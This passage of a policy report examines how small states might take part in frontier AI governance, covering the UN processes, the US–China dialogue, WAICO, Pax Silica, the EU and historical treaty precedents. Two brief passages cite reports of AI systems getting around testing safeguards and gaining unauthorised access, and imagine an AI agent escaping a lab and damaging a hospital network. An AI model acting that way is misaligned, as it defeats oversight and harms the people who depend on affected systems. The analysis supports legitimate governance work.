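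Afterwards, Støre said participants agreed that governments could not ignore the warnings about AI's risks. Experts from interested states will look at ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. This is the closest thing so far to preparatory talks on a frontier AI regime, and small states can probably join by volunteering an expert. Romania has already offered to contribute to thematic groups. Contributing will be harder for a government with only two or three people who understand AI evaluation.

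France held separate talks that included companies. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, some by video, at a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Macron's listed priorities included independent public assessment of the most advanced models and better sharing of alerts after serious incidents. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, called the declaration weak, and it sets no shared limits on risk.

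Three of the six countries, Finland, Norway and Bahrain, have fewer than ten million people, so being small did not prevent a country from signing. Still, more companies than governments signed. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

### The United Nations

The UN's work on AI governance grew out of the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, in which governments agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Two Forum members, Sweden and Zambia, co-facilitated the Compact negotiations. Facilitators hear every delegation, write the drafts and judge when a text is ready. They cannot impose terms, but they choose the wording that delegations negotiate over.

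In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Costa Rica and Spain facilitated the negotiations. The panel has forty experts, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. The Dialogue is an annual meeting, held in Geneva in 2026 and planned for New York in 2027. El Salvador and Estonia appear to have served as its first co-chairs. Small states have therefore helped run each stage of the UN process, although it produces evidence and discussion rather than rules.

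The Panel took up frontier AI on 21 September 2026, the day the Call was launched, with its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call and the brief in the same statement and encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to engage with the Panel (Asianet Newsable, 2026). A few days earlier, he had called "runaway artificial intelligence" one of three existential threats. The Panel gives governments that can't test models themselves a source of advice other than companies and great powers. But it has no right to inspect laboratories, so it depends on what developers choose to tell it.

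Guterres's own support will not last long, since his term is ending.

#### The November vote

The next General Assembly text on AI was a Russian draft supporting the work of the Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes all 193 UN members, approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57. 72news.ru (2026), relaying the Russian agency TASS, reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft and that Brazil, India and China voted for it.

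Russian reports give 42 abstentions on the AI governance draft, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade resolution that the committee passed the same day, so it may have mistakenly used one vote's figure for both.

The draft has thirteen points and excludes military uses of AI. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reports that it calls for wider access to AI for developing countries, for the protection of human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and for preventing a few companies and states from monopolising the technology. Many small states would agree with all three. The objections were largely about procedure and who steers the process:

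- The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the substantive discussions there had started.
- Britain said the vote showed that there was no consensus.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

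Forum members split over the text. Belarus sponsored it, Switzerland voted against it, and Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. Zambia had helped to run the Compact negotiations two years earlier and knows the UN process well, but a seat at a meeting in New York is of limited use to a country that can't pay for people to prepare for it.

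The Assembly's full membership is due to take up the draft in December. Such resolutions don't bind governments or companies, so even a large majority could not make a developer open a model to inspectors. But a majority could create a UN body, fund it and give it a mandate, as the Assembly did with the Panel.

#### The Security Council

The Security Council can bind every UN member, but each of its five permanent members can veto a decision. CNews reports that at a Council meeting on AI in September 2026, the American representative opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations, while China called for limits and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position served some major powers' attempts to keep their superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. Because these two permanent members disagree, the Council is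 unlikely to write rules for frontier developers soon.

Small states can sit on the Council only if they win election, and the Forum was founded for contests of this kind. Companies can address the Council without being elected. In November, Frederick Humphries of Microsoft told it that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack had fallen below 24 hours, EconoTimes reported.

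Individuals also have seats elsewhere in the UN system. Singapore's Josephine Teo is a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU set up in 2026 and which also has American and Chinese representatives, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026).

### Washington and Beijing

The talks that could matter most include only the United States and China. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a direct channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and says "super intelligence" instead,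 so the American name doesn't mean the talks are only about machines far cleverer than people. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) also reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech that month to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences on AI.

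Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. An oral understanding is hard for other governments to check or build on. VOA also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation", so he probably would not want to bring the dialogue's results to the UN.

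Small states have no seat in the announced channel, which is bilateral, and neither government's announcement provides for telling third countries about an incident. If an AI agent escaped an American laboratory and damaged a hospital network in Fiji, the agreement would give Fiji no claim to a warning. The Call for Control asks for shared reporting among governments generally, which would suit small states much better. However, any testing practice that Washington and Beijing both adopted would cover most of the world's frontier models, and small states would benefit from it even though they had not been consulted.

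The American government's arrangement with its own companies is narrower still. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No foreign government is a party to it. Good audits could benefit small states, but those states can't see the audits or complain to anyone if a company stops cooperating.

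### WAICO and Pax Silica

Each of the two powers has also built a larger coalition. Neither coalition was designed to regulate frontier models, but both could affect which countries cooperate on regulating them.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 with Guterres present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement had 38 signatories by November. That month, China's legislature ratified it and the foreign ministry invited more countries to join (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, a personal newsletter). The agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, according to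 the Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026), though this may be the date for Russia alone.

The agreement's stated aims include making AI beneficial, safe and fair. According to The Straits Times, its practical work is to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to help developing countries build their capabilities. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) reports that Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and an AI weather system for thirty countries. These offers resemble Digital FOSS's work but have much more funding.

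WAICO held its first summit in Beijing in November. Iran, which had joined in August, proposed a department for AI ethics and called for fair and affordable access to models and computing power for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Small states can join as full members, but it is unclear how much their votes will count, as Xinhua's account of the agreement describes principles such as "extensive consultation" but no voting rules.

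The Business Times' *Waico* points out that no G7 or EU country was among the organisation's 29 founders. It also argues that the organisation could shape how countries use AI even without formal authority. That seems plausible for technical standards, which spread when governments buy equipment that follows them. It is less plausible for rules on frontier models, because the American companies that build many of these models answer to a government outside the organisation.

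Pax Silica is a US-led coalition, launched at the end of 2025, to secure the supply chains AI depends on, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It had 24 members in September 2026, including Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. The European Commission has signed on behalf of the whole EU, according to Zerkalo.az (2026), an Azerbaijani site relaying the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. So small EU countries belong to Pax Silica through the Commission, whether or not they would have joined alone.

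Members discuss suppliers and investment and say little about how a laboratory should test a model, but the coalition matters to any country that wants chips. The planned hub in the Philippines, on about 1,600 hectares north of Manila, would be the first site that members develop together. In mid-November the two governments had not signed the agreement but wanted to do so by the end of the year, according to *Pax Silica debate a 'straw man'?* (2026) in the Philippine Star. Angelo Kairos dela Cruz, who directs a climate and energy policy group in Manila, said there were still no details about who would own the land, the data or the chips, and he expected the Philippines to control little beyond raw materials and labour. A country of one million people would probably have more trouble getting these details than the Philippines, which has more than 110 million.

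#### Pressure to choose

On 16 August 2026 Reuters reported that the United States was preparing to tell a dozen countries that they essentially had to pick a side, and it would shut them out of Pax Silica if they joined the Chinese framework. Five days later the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials had lobbied south-east Asian governments heavily before WAICO's launch and offered them "exclusive privileges" for their support. The Straits Times relayed both reports in September.

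Reuters reported only an intention, and it is not clear how many governments have since received the warning or whether Washington has excluded anyone. Kazakhstan belonged to both groups in early August, IANS reported, and a month later its president signed the Call for Control as well. If Washington enforced the threat, Kazakhstan would be among the first countries affected. Beijing doesn't seem to demand the same exclusivity. In October it invited the European Commission to join WAICO despite the Commission's place in Pax Silica. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States too, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. There was no prospect that Trump would accept, so the second invitation carried no risk for China.

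South-east Asian countries have quickly split between the two groups. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar were founding members of WAICO, while Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica. Teo told Singapore's parliament in September that ASEAN had no position on either, and Singapore was then still considering an invitation to WAICO. A small state that depends on American chips and Chinese loans has good reason to put off choosing a side for as long as it can, and a joint text on frontier AI that looked like support for one camp would make that harder.

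### Testing institutes and the European Union

Governments can also influence frontier AI by learning to test it. Several have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced models, and ten members founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The founders included the European Union, Kenya, Singapore, the United States, Britain and Japan. The network has no power over companies. Its members compare methods, so a government needs some technical staff to contribute or to use what it learns.

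Countries outside the network's founding group can get some of the same knowledge through bilateral deals. On 12 November 2026 British and Norwegian ministers agreed to closer work between the UK's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, including on testing and evaluation, and to exchange knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* also proposes that the two countries look for ways their initiatives could strengthen international cooperation. Britain had not signed Norway's Call at the launch, so the statement gives Støre's government another way to work with Britain. Few small states have as much to offer in return as Norway, which brings clean energy and secure digital infrastructure to the partnership.

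The EU gives its smaller members a vote on law that binds foreign companies, which the UN can't do. Its AI Act applies to developers that sell models in the EU, wherever they are based. Before the first European Council meeting devoted to AI, in November 2026, Finland and Estonia wrote a letter asking for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Hungary had asked in October for national contact points in case a provider lost control of a model, and for a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which relayed Politico's reporting. All three countries belong to the Forum, and the requests they took to the EU are much more specific than anything Digital FOSS has published on frontier AI.

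## What would small states want from a frontier AI regime, and do they agree?

Most Forum members will buy frontier AI from abroad and will sometimes be harmed by it, and their regulators have no domestic developer to license or inspect. Their interests are therefore fairly consistent: protection from harm by systems that foreign companies build, early warning of serious incidents, access to the technology and to people who can evaluate it, and a say in the rules.

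### The interests they share

The Call for Control, a leaders' appeal that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, stated that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems (text on the Finnish president's website). The United States can require its laboratories by law to test more carefully, but an international testing rule is the only kind available to most Forum members, so they have more to gain from one.

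They also have less to fall back on. A country of 100,000 people may have one main port, one large hospital and two mobile networks, so a single successful attack could bring much of the country to a halt. Natural disasters are the nearest parallel. António Guterres told small states in 2019 that rebuilding after one can cost them more than a year's national output. Their governments would want to know who pays for the damage from an attack, but the Call contains nothing on compensation.

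Early warning would need more detail than the Call provides. Its signatories ask for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" without specifying what counts as serious, how soon a company or government must report, or who receives the report. Small states should care most about who receives it. The 1986 convention on early notification, written after the Chernobyl accident, requires a state to inform the countries that a release of radiation may affect, whether or not they have nuclear plants. A similar rule for AI would give Fiji a claim to a warning, which it would not receive if only governments with testing institutes exchanged reports.

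Access can mean at least three things. A government may want affordable use of a good model, computing power for its own researchers, or someone it trusts to examine a model before a ministry buys it. Papua New Guinea, a newcomer to AI, mainly needs affordable use and trusted advice, while the United Arab Emirates wants advanced chips. The Call best covers advice, by asking for expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. Its signatories also say they want to reduce risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but they do not commit to supplying anything.

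The demand for a say in the rules already appears in the Playbook and in Burhan Gafoor's remarks about technology companies. When Zambia abstained in November 2026, it added the practical condition that funding be secured so that poorer countries can take part in the talks.

UNDP adds an interest that diplomats seldom raise, which is choosing deliberately which AI models a government uses. Its July 2026 study drew on workshops, stakeholder sessions and work inside eleven countries and territories, and it neither ranks them nor recommends one model of regulation. It lists software update cycles among the places where officials make important decisions about AI without meaning to. If a supplier replaces the model inside a tax office's software during a routine update, the government has adopted a new frontier model without anyone there choosing it.

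A frontier regime could address this with little effort by requiring developers to tell customers when a model changes and to pass on the test results. At least in an ordinary year, that would help a small state more than a clause about capability thresholds. The study also found that civil servants often use AI without approval processes or clear lines of accountability, so a government that received an early warning about a model might not know which of its offices were using it unless it kept a list.

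Eleven cases can't represent 108 countries, and these governments were already working with UNDP, so they probably pay more attention to AI than most. But the pattern in these cases, where contracts or updates determine more than policy does, is likely to be more common in countries with fewer specialists.

### What a promise not to build would cost

A strict frontier regime might ask countries without frontier developers to promise not to acquire any. Each new developer adds a company to inspect and a place from which a dangerous model could leak, so the countries that already have developers would like the number to stay small. The Call doesn't include this request, but small states should work out their answer in advance, because they would be giving up more than it seems.

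Most Forum members would lose nothing today by making this promise. Lesotho and Nauru, for example, can't do what they would be promising not to do. A government that followed the World Bank's advice to use and adapt existing AI would already be keeping the promise.

How much a country gives up later depends on how the promise defines a frontier model. A fixed threshold of computing power or ability stays the same while the price of reaching it falls. If a model costs $1 billion to train and, for illustration, the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could match it after five years for about $4 million, which a university consortium or a mid-sized bank might afford. By then the promise would forbid models that nobody in the country had thought of as frontier AI, perhaps including a good model in the national language.

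A line that moves with the most capable models would avoid this, because it would always cover only the top few systems. But it would stop covering a model that could help someone attack a power grid once that model fell behind the leaders, even though the model would be just as dangerous. Governments could use a moving line for the promise not to build and a fixed one for the duty to test.

Giving up the right to build would also leave a country more dependent on foreign suppliers. If a supplier or its government cut off service, a country that had kept the right could at least try to develop a substitute, alone or with neighbours, instead of only looking for another supplier. Few members could do this quickly, so the right would help little in the first months of a crisis, but it would matter more over ten years. A promise not to build would preserve most of this benefit if it lapsed after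 five years unless its signatories renewed it, or if it ended when suppliers withheld service.

A few members would weigh all this very differently, most clearly the United Arab Emirates. It has built its own family of models, Falcon, and invested in very large data centres and nationally controlled computing power, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*. It also has plenty of energy, which data centres need. Varghese, in *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*, reports that Abu Dhabi has signed a multibillion-dollar deal for one of the world's largest data-centre hubs, built with American technology, and is using its ties with Washington to secure some of the most advanced chips.

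For the Emirates, a promise not to build would mean abandoning an industrial strategy. A moving line wouldn't help, since it would still cover exactly the systems the country might hope to build. But the Emirates signed the Call, which is compatible with that strategy as long as control means testing and reporting, which a rich developer can afford. The two would stop being compatible if control came to mean a limit on who may build.

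Singapore has a milder version of the same interest. Its government defended joining Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, by pointing to investment in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, which The Straits Times describes as key industries for the country. Switzerland has supercomputers and two strong technical universities, and the Nordic members have cheap, clean power. Any of these countries could object to a ban just to keep the option of building a rival to the American laboratories, even if they had no plans to do so.

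### Counting memberships

States with shared interests may still differ politically. One way to look for such differences among the Forum's 108 members is to see which of them have joined four groups that bear on AI rules: the signatories of the Call, the China-led organisation WAICO, Pax Silica and the European Union.

This count uses a membership list that Trinidad and Tobago's public administration ministry published in May 2022. The list of WAICO's 29 founders comes from Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The site is known for cars, but its list matches the ten African and twelve Asian founders that Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counted on the day of the signing, as well as the other founders that Reuters named.

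Ten Forum members have joined Pax Silica, though that count could be off by one or two because published totals for the coalition differ. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) named the members in late June, including seven from the Forum. Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) adds Panama, and El Salvador and Paraguay signed at about the same time. For the whole coalition, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives 25 signatories in August, while The Straits Times gives 24 members in September.

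| Group | Date and source of the list | Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 21 September 2026, President of the Republic of Finland | 11: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| WAICO founders | 16 July 2026, Supercar Blondie, checked against Reuters | 11: Belarus, Cambodia, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Lesotho, Nicaragua, Oman, Senegal, Serbia, Tajikistan, Zambia |
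| Pax Silica | June 2026, The National and Business Standard, plus El Salvador and Paraguay | 10: Costa Rica, El Salvador, Finland, Norway, Panama, Paraguay, Qatar, Singapore, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |
| European Union | November 2026, the EU's 27 member states | 17: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |

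Some countries appear more than once, so the table covers 39 different members. The 69 missing from it, almost two-thirds of the Forum, include every Caribbean and Pacific island member, along with Rwanda, New Zealand and Switzerland. No African member signed the Call at its launch or joined Pax Silica, and only three helped found WAICO.

None of the eleven Forum members that founded WAICO, the Chinese organisation, signed the Call or belongs to Pax Silica or the EU. Neighbours have often joined different coalitions. Singapore is in Pax Silica, while its ASEAN partners Cambodia and Laos, both thanked in the Playbook, were among WAICO's founders. Costa Rica and Nicaragua belong to opposite coalitions, as do the United Arab Emirates and Oman. Latvia signed the Call, and neighbouring Belarus joined WAICO.

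The number of uncommitted members has probably fallen below 69 since the summer. Nine more countries had signed WAICO's agreement by November, and some of them may be Forum members. Singapore was still weighing its invitation in September, and at least one later list shows it in both groups without citing an announcement. The Call remains open for leaders to endorse.

The split between the Forum's WAICO founders and its signatories of the Call is also weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which are too populous for the Forum, founded WAICO in July and signed the Call in September, so a government can evidently join a Chinese-led body that offers training and standards and also want independent testing of frontier models. The Forum's WAICO founders may not have signed the Call because they disagreed with it, or because the Finnish and Norwegian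 governments didn't ask them in time. Eight of the Forum's eleven signatories are European, as one would expect if those two governments had started with the people they knew.

Pax Silica causes more difficulty, because its members have begun to sign texts on AI regulation as well as on supplies. At the June summit, 35 countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in which, according to the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they support "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the coalition, said that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", The National reported. The statement does not rule out testing before release, and it refers to "secure and trusted" AI. But an American diplomat could easily call a mandatory test a restriction,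 and four Forum members, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the Emirates, would then have to explain how signing the Call fits with belonging to the coalition.

Three Forum members, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, went further in November by joining seven larger countries in the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The ten governments agreed that protecting sensitive technology, including software and knowledge, from theft or acquisition by hostile actors is "a shared endeavor". They also plan working groups, including one on security and resilience.

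*UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (The National, 2026) quotes Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister who signed for his country in January, on the benefits of membership. He said it brought structured "access to technology that a lot of countries do not have", as well as seats at the table and faster approval for investments in the United States. He valued the access partly because others lacked it. If the Forum asked for wider access to advanced AI, as a member such as Laos would want, the Emirates would be asking its closest technology partner to share more widely a privilege that the Emirates had just obtained.

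### What votes on military AI can show

Voting records are a second test, because they cover countries that have joined nothing. The General Assembly has voted several times on military uses of AI, and the table below gives the totals from its records. The last column shows the minimum number of Forum members that voted in favour, calculated by assuming that all 85 UN members outside the Forum did so. The real numbers are higher.

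| Subject | Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Forum members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 78/241, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | At least 67 |
| Autonomous weapons | 79/62, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | At least 81 |
| AI in the military domain | 79/239, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | At least 74 |
| AI in nuclear command | 80/23, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | At least 33 |

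At least three-quarters of the Forum voted the same way in 2024 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Austria, a Forum member, led the drafting of both texts. Caribbean governments had already called for a binding international instrument at a meeting in Trinidad and Tobago in September 2023. So the island states missing from the AI coalitions do take positions on AI when they think a question concerns them.

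The exceptions follow security interests. Belarus and Russia voted against both resolutions on autonomous weapons. The United Arab Emirates abstained in 2023. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania abstained on the 2024 text in committee, plausibly because they border Russia or Belarus and don't want to limit their own defences under rules that Moscow rejects.

The vote on nuclear command is the most useful one for judging a frontier regime. The resolution dealt with the risks of putting AI into the systems through which leaders control nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia both voted against it. It received 48 fewer votes in favor than the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, and many of the countries that abstained were American allies. Small states seem to vote together fairly readily on general principles, but less so when a text applies to the systems of a power that protects them.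 A frontier regime with binding duties would apply to American and Chinese laboratories.

These votes are limited evidence of what small states would want from a frontier regime. Governments risked little by voting for the resolutions, which mostly asked for reports and consultations, and no supplier threatened to withhold chips over them. The resolutions also concern weapons, while a frontier regime would mostly regulate civilian companies. A government might want strict rules on autonomous weapons and none on the model behind its tax office's chatbot.

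The record on civilian AI is shorter and mixed. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping countries build their capabilities, both without a vote. The Russian-drafted text of November 2026 split the Forum, although much of its content resembled what the Assembly had accepted two years earlier. A Forum position would have to avoid the same quarrel over sponsors and procedure, ideally by not mentioning the Call, WAICO or Pax Silica.

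### Where a common position looks feasible

A demand for early warning has the best chance of success. It would require almost nothing from small states, it favours no camp, and members on both sides of the US–China divide need it equally. An agreement worth signing would have to name the recipients, which should be every government whose people or systems an incident may affect, and set a deadline in hours or days. Pax Silica members would fairly object that a detailed report of a security weakness also shows attackers how to exploit it. The warning could therefore list the affected products and what to switch off, without explaining how the attack works.

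Members could agree almost as easily to ask for notice of model changes, with a summary of test results. This request follows from what UNDP found in government offices, and few members have any commercial reason to oppose it. Members could probably also agree to ask for regional help with evaluation, so that a group of Caribbean or southern African governments could share a few specialists. The Call already contains a version of this request, and China and the United States both say they want to help other countries benefit from AI. Funding for poor countries' experts to attend the talks, which Zambia raised, should be uncontroversial among members but would probably be less welcome to those asked to pay.

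Agreement on independent testing before release is less certain. Eleven members have endorsed it by signing the Call, and the aims Xinhua reported for WAICO, which include safety, at least don't conflict with it. The members could probably agree that developers should let qualified outsiders test the most capable models and publish the main findings. They would disagree over whether testing should be compulsory and whether a failed test should block a release, because Washington's partners would hesitate over anything the Americans call restriction.

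The members seem unlikely to agree on some demands. A promise not to build frontier AI would fail because of the Emirates alone, even if it required no sacrifice from a hundred other members. A demand that all members get access to advanced chips or the most capable models would set countries without access against those that have negotiated their own and agreed to guard the technology. The members would also struggle to agree on who should run an international institution, where it should be based and whether its inspectors could enter a laboratory, since Belarus and Estonia, for example, would each suspect any arrangement that suited the other's allies.

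## What have small states achieved in earlier negotiations?

Forum members could probably agree on a few modest demands, such as early warning of AI incidents. It is harder to judge whether larger states would listen, and the best evidence is how they responded to small states in the past. Since 1958, great powers have signed treaties that included small states' ideas, but have ignored a treaty that small states wrote.

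| Campaign | Who led it | Means | Result | Did the powerful states accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1958–61 | Ireland | A short draft, revised every year | A call for a treaty, which followed in 1968 | Yes, once Washington changed its mind |
| The seabed, 1967–82 | Malta, then developing countries | A new legal principle and a long conference | "Common heritage of mankind" in the law of the sea convention | Mostly, after changes in 1994; the United States never ratified it |
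| Climate, 1990–2023 | Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) | Joint positions, drafts and larger allies | The 1.5°C aim and a fund for loss and damage | Yes, without binding cuts or compensation |
| Ban on nuclear weapons, 2016–17 | Austria, Ireland, Mexico and others | A majority vote | A complete ban | No |
| Access to the G20, from 2009 | 30 small and medium-sized states, convened by Singapore | Joint statements | Regular invitations for Singapore | Yes, at little cost |
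| Cybersecurity, 2021–25 | Singapore's ambassador, as chair | Drafting and mediation | A directory of contacts and a permanent UN forum | Yes, but nothing in it is binding |

### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, wanted to keep the number close to that. Ireland had no bomb and no nuclear industry. Opposition politicians in Dublin complained that "a tiny country" had no business giving opinions on such matters, as the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*.

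Aiken proposed a bargain in which countries with nuclear weapons would not supply them to others and countries without them would not make any. In October 1958 he offered it as an amendment to a seventeen-country resolution on suspending nuclear tests. The United States was planning to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and the declassified papers behind the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* confirm that American diplomats opposed him at first.

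Aiken saw that his draft would fail, so he withdrew it and asked for a vote on a single paragraph, which stated only that more nuclear-armed states would make peace and disarmament harder. Thirty-seven countries voted for it, none voted against, and 44 abstained, most of them aligned with the West.

Aiken brought his proposal back to the General Assembly every year. It passed his first full resolution in 1959 and the next in 1960, by 68 votes to none with 26 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960). Between sessions, Ireland's ambassador, Frederick Boland, built relationships with the UN secretariat and the deputy head of the American mission, looking for wording that Washington could tolerate. Aiken also brought extra staff from Dublin for the 1961 session.

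By then John F. Kennedy was president, and he was willing to overrule the NATO governments that had objected. The Irish delegation drafted its 1961 text to avoid the subject of sharing weapons within an alliance. Its initial draft, published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, asked the nuclear powers only to "use their best endeavours" to reach an agreement. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December 1961. In The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*, an Irish delegate who was there remembers the decision as fully unanimous. O'Driscoll, however, writes that Ireland got around French objections by using acclamation, without a count of votes.

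The major powers then negotiated for seven years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968, and Ireland was the first to sign, according to the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*. The treaty's first two articles contain the bargain Aiken had proposed ten years earlier. Ireland took no part in drafting the details, because its government thought the nuclear powers had the knowledge and the interest to settle them. France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons by 1968, did not join until 1992.

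The United States and the Soviet Union might well have written a similar treaty without Ireland, since both had reasons to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was especially worried about a West German bomb. But Aiken set out the bargain early and gave them a text that no government had voted against. He also understood that only the superpowers could make the agreement and that it would suit them both.

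Washington and Beijing have already promised to warn each other about AI incidents. The Forum could ask them to extend those warnings to other affected countries. Like Aiken's request, this one would build on something both sides have accepted.

Ireland's success had a drawback that would recur in a frontier AI regime. Seán MacEntee, the deputy prime minister, attacked the plan inside the cabinet in January 1961, and critics of the NPT have since repeated his questions about sovereignty, inequality and enforcement. Countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons are still waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm, and countries that promised not to build frontier models could have the same complaint.

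### Malta and the seabed

On 1 November 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, told a committee of the General Assembly that the deep seabed should belong to everyone and that an international agency should manage it. Mining companies were becoming interested in the metals there, and only a few rich countries had the technology to reach them. Malta had been independent for three years and could not have stopped seabed mining on its own.

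Pardo's principle, the "common heritage of mankind", was popular with developing countries, which held a majority in the General Assembly. The Assembly endorsed it in 1970 with no votes against, and it became Article 136 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. The idea also spread well beyond the oceans. Lupel and colleagues quote a Singaporean researcher's claim that every major treaty on the global commons has since referred to it, but the Paris Agreement on climate change doesn't use the phrase.

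The United States voted against the convention in 1982, mainly over the mining rules, which would have required companies to share technology and accept limits on production. Most other industrial countries also stayed out until a further agreement in 1994 removed or softened these rules. The United States has still not ratified the convention, so it isn't bound by Malta's principle, which is still in the treaty. It may also be the country keenest to mine. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the international seabed under American law.

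Small states did not all want the same thing from the convention either. It gave coastal countries economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from shore, a large gain for islands. According to Lupel and colleagues, the sea areas of small island developing states are on average 28 times larger than their land. More than fifty landlocked or hemmed-in countries, including Singapore, formed a separate group because they would get little or nothing from these zones. Forum members that want access to advanced AI would likewise face opposition from members that already have it, and from the companies and governments that control it.

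Singapore contributed mainly by running the talks. Tommy Koh presided over the last two years of the UN Law of the Sea conference, which worked by consensus and put off voting until the end. Delegations traded concessions across subjects, so a country might accept rules on mining in return for rights of passage through straits. Koh helped governments reach a deal, but the United States didn't sign it. Singapore also presided over the talks on the 2023 High Seas Treaty, which covers marine life beyond national waters.

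### The island states and the climate

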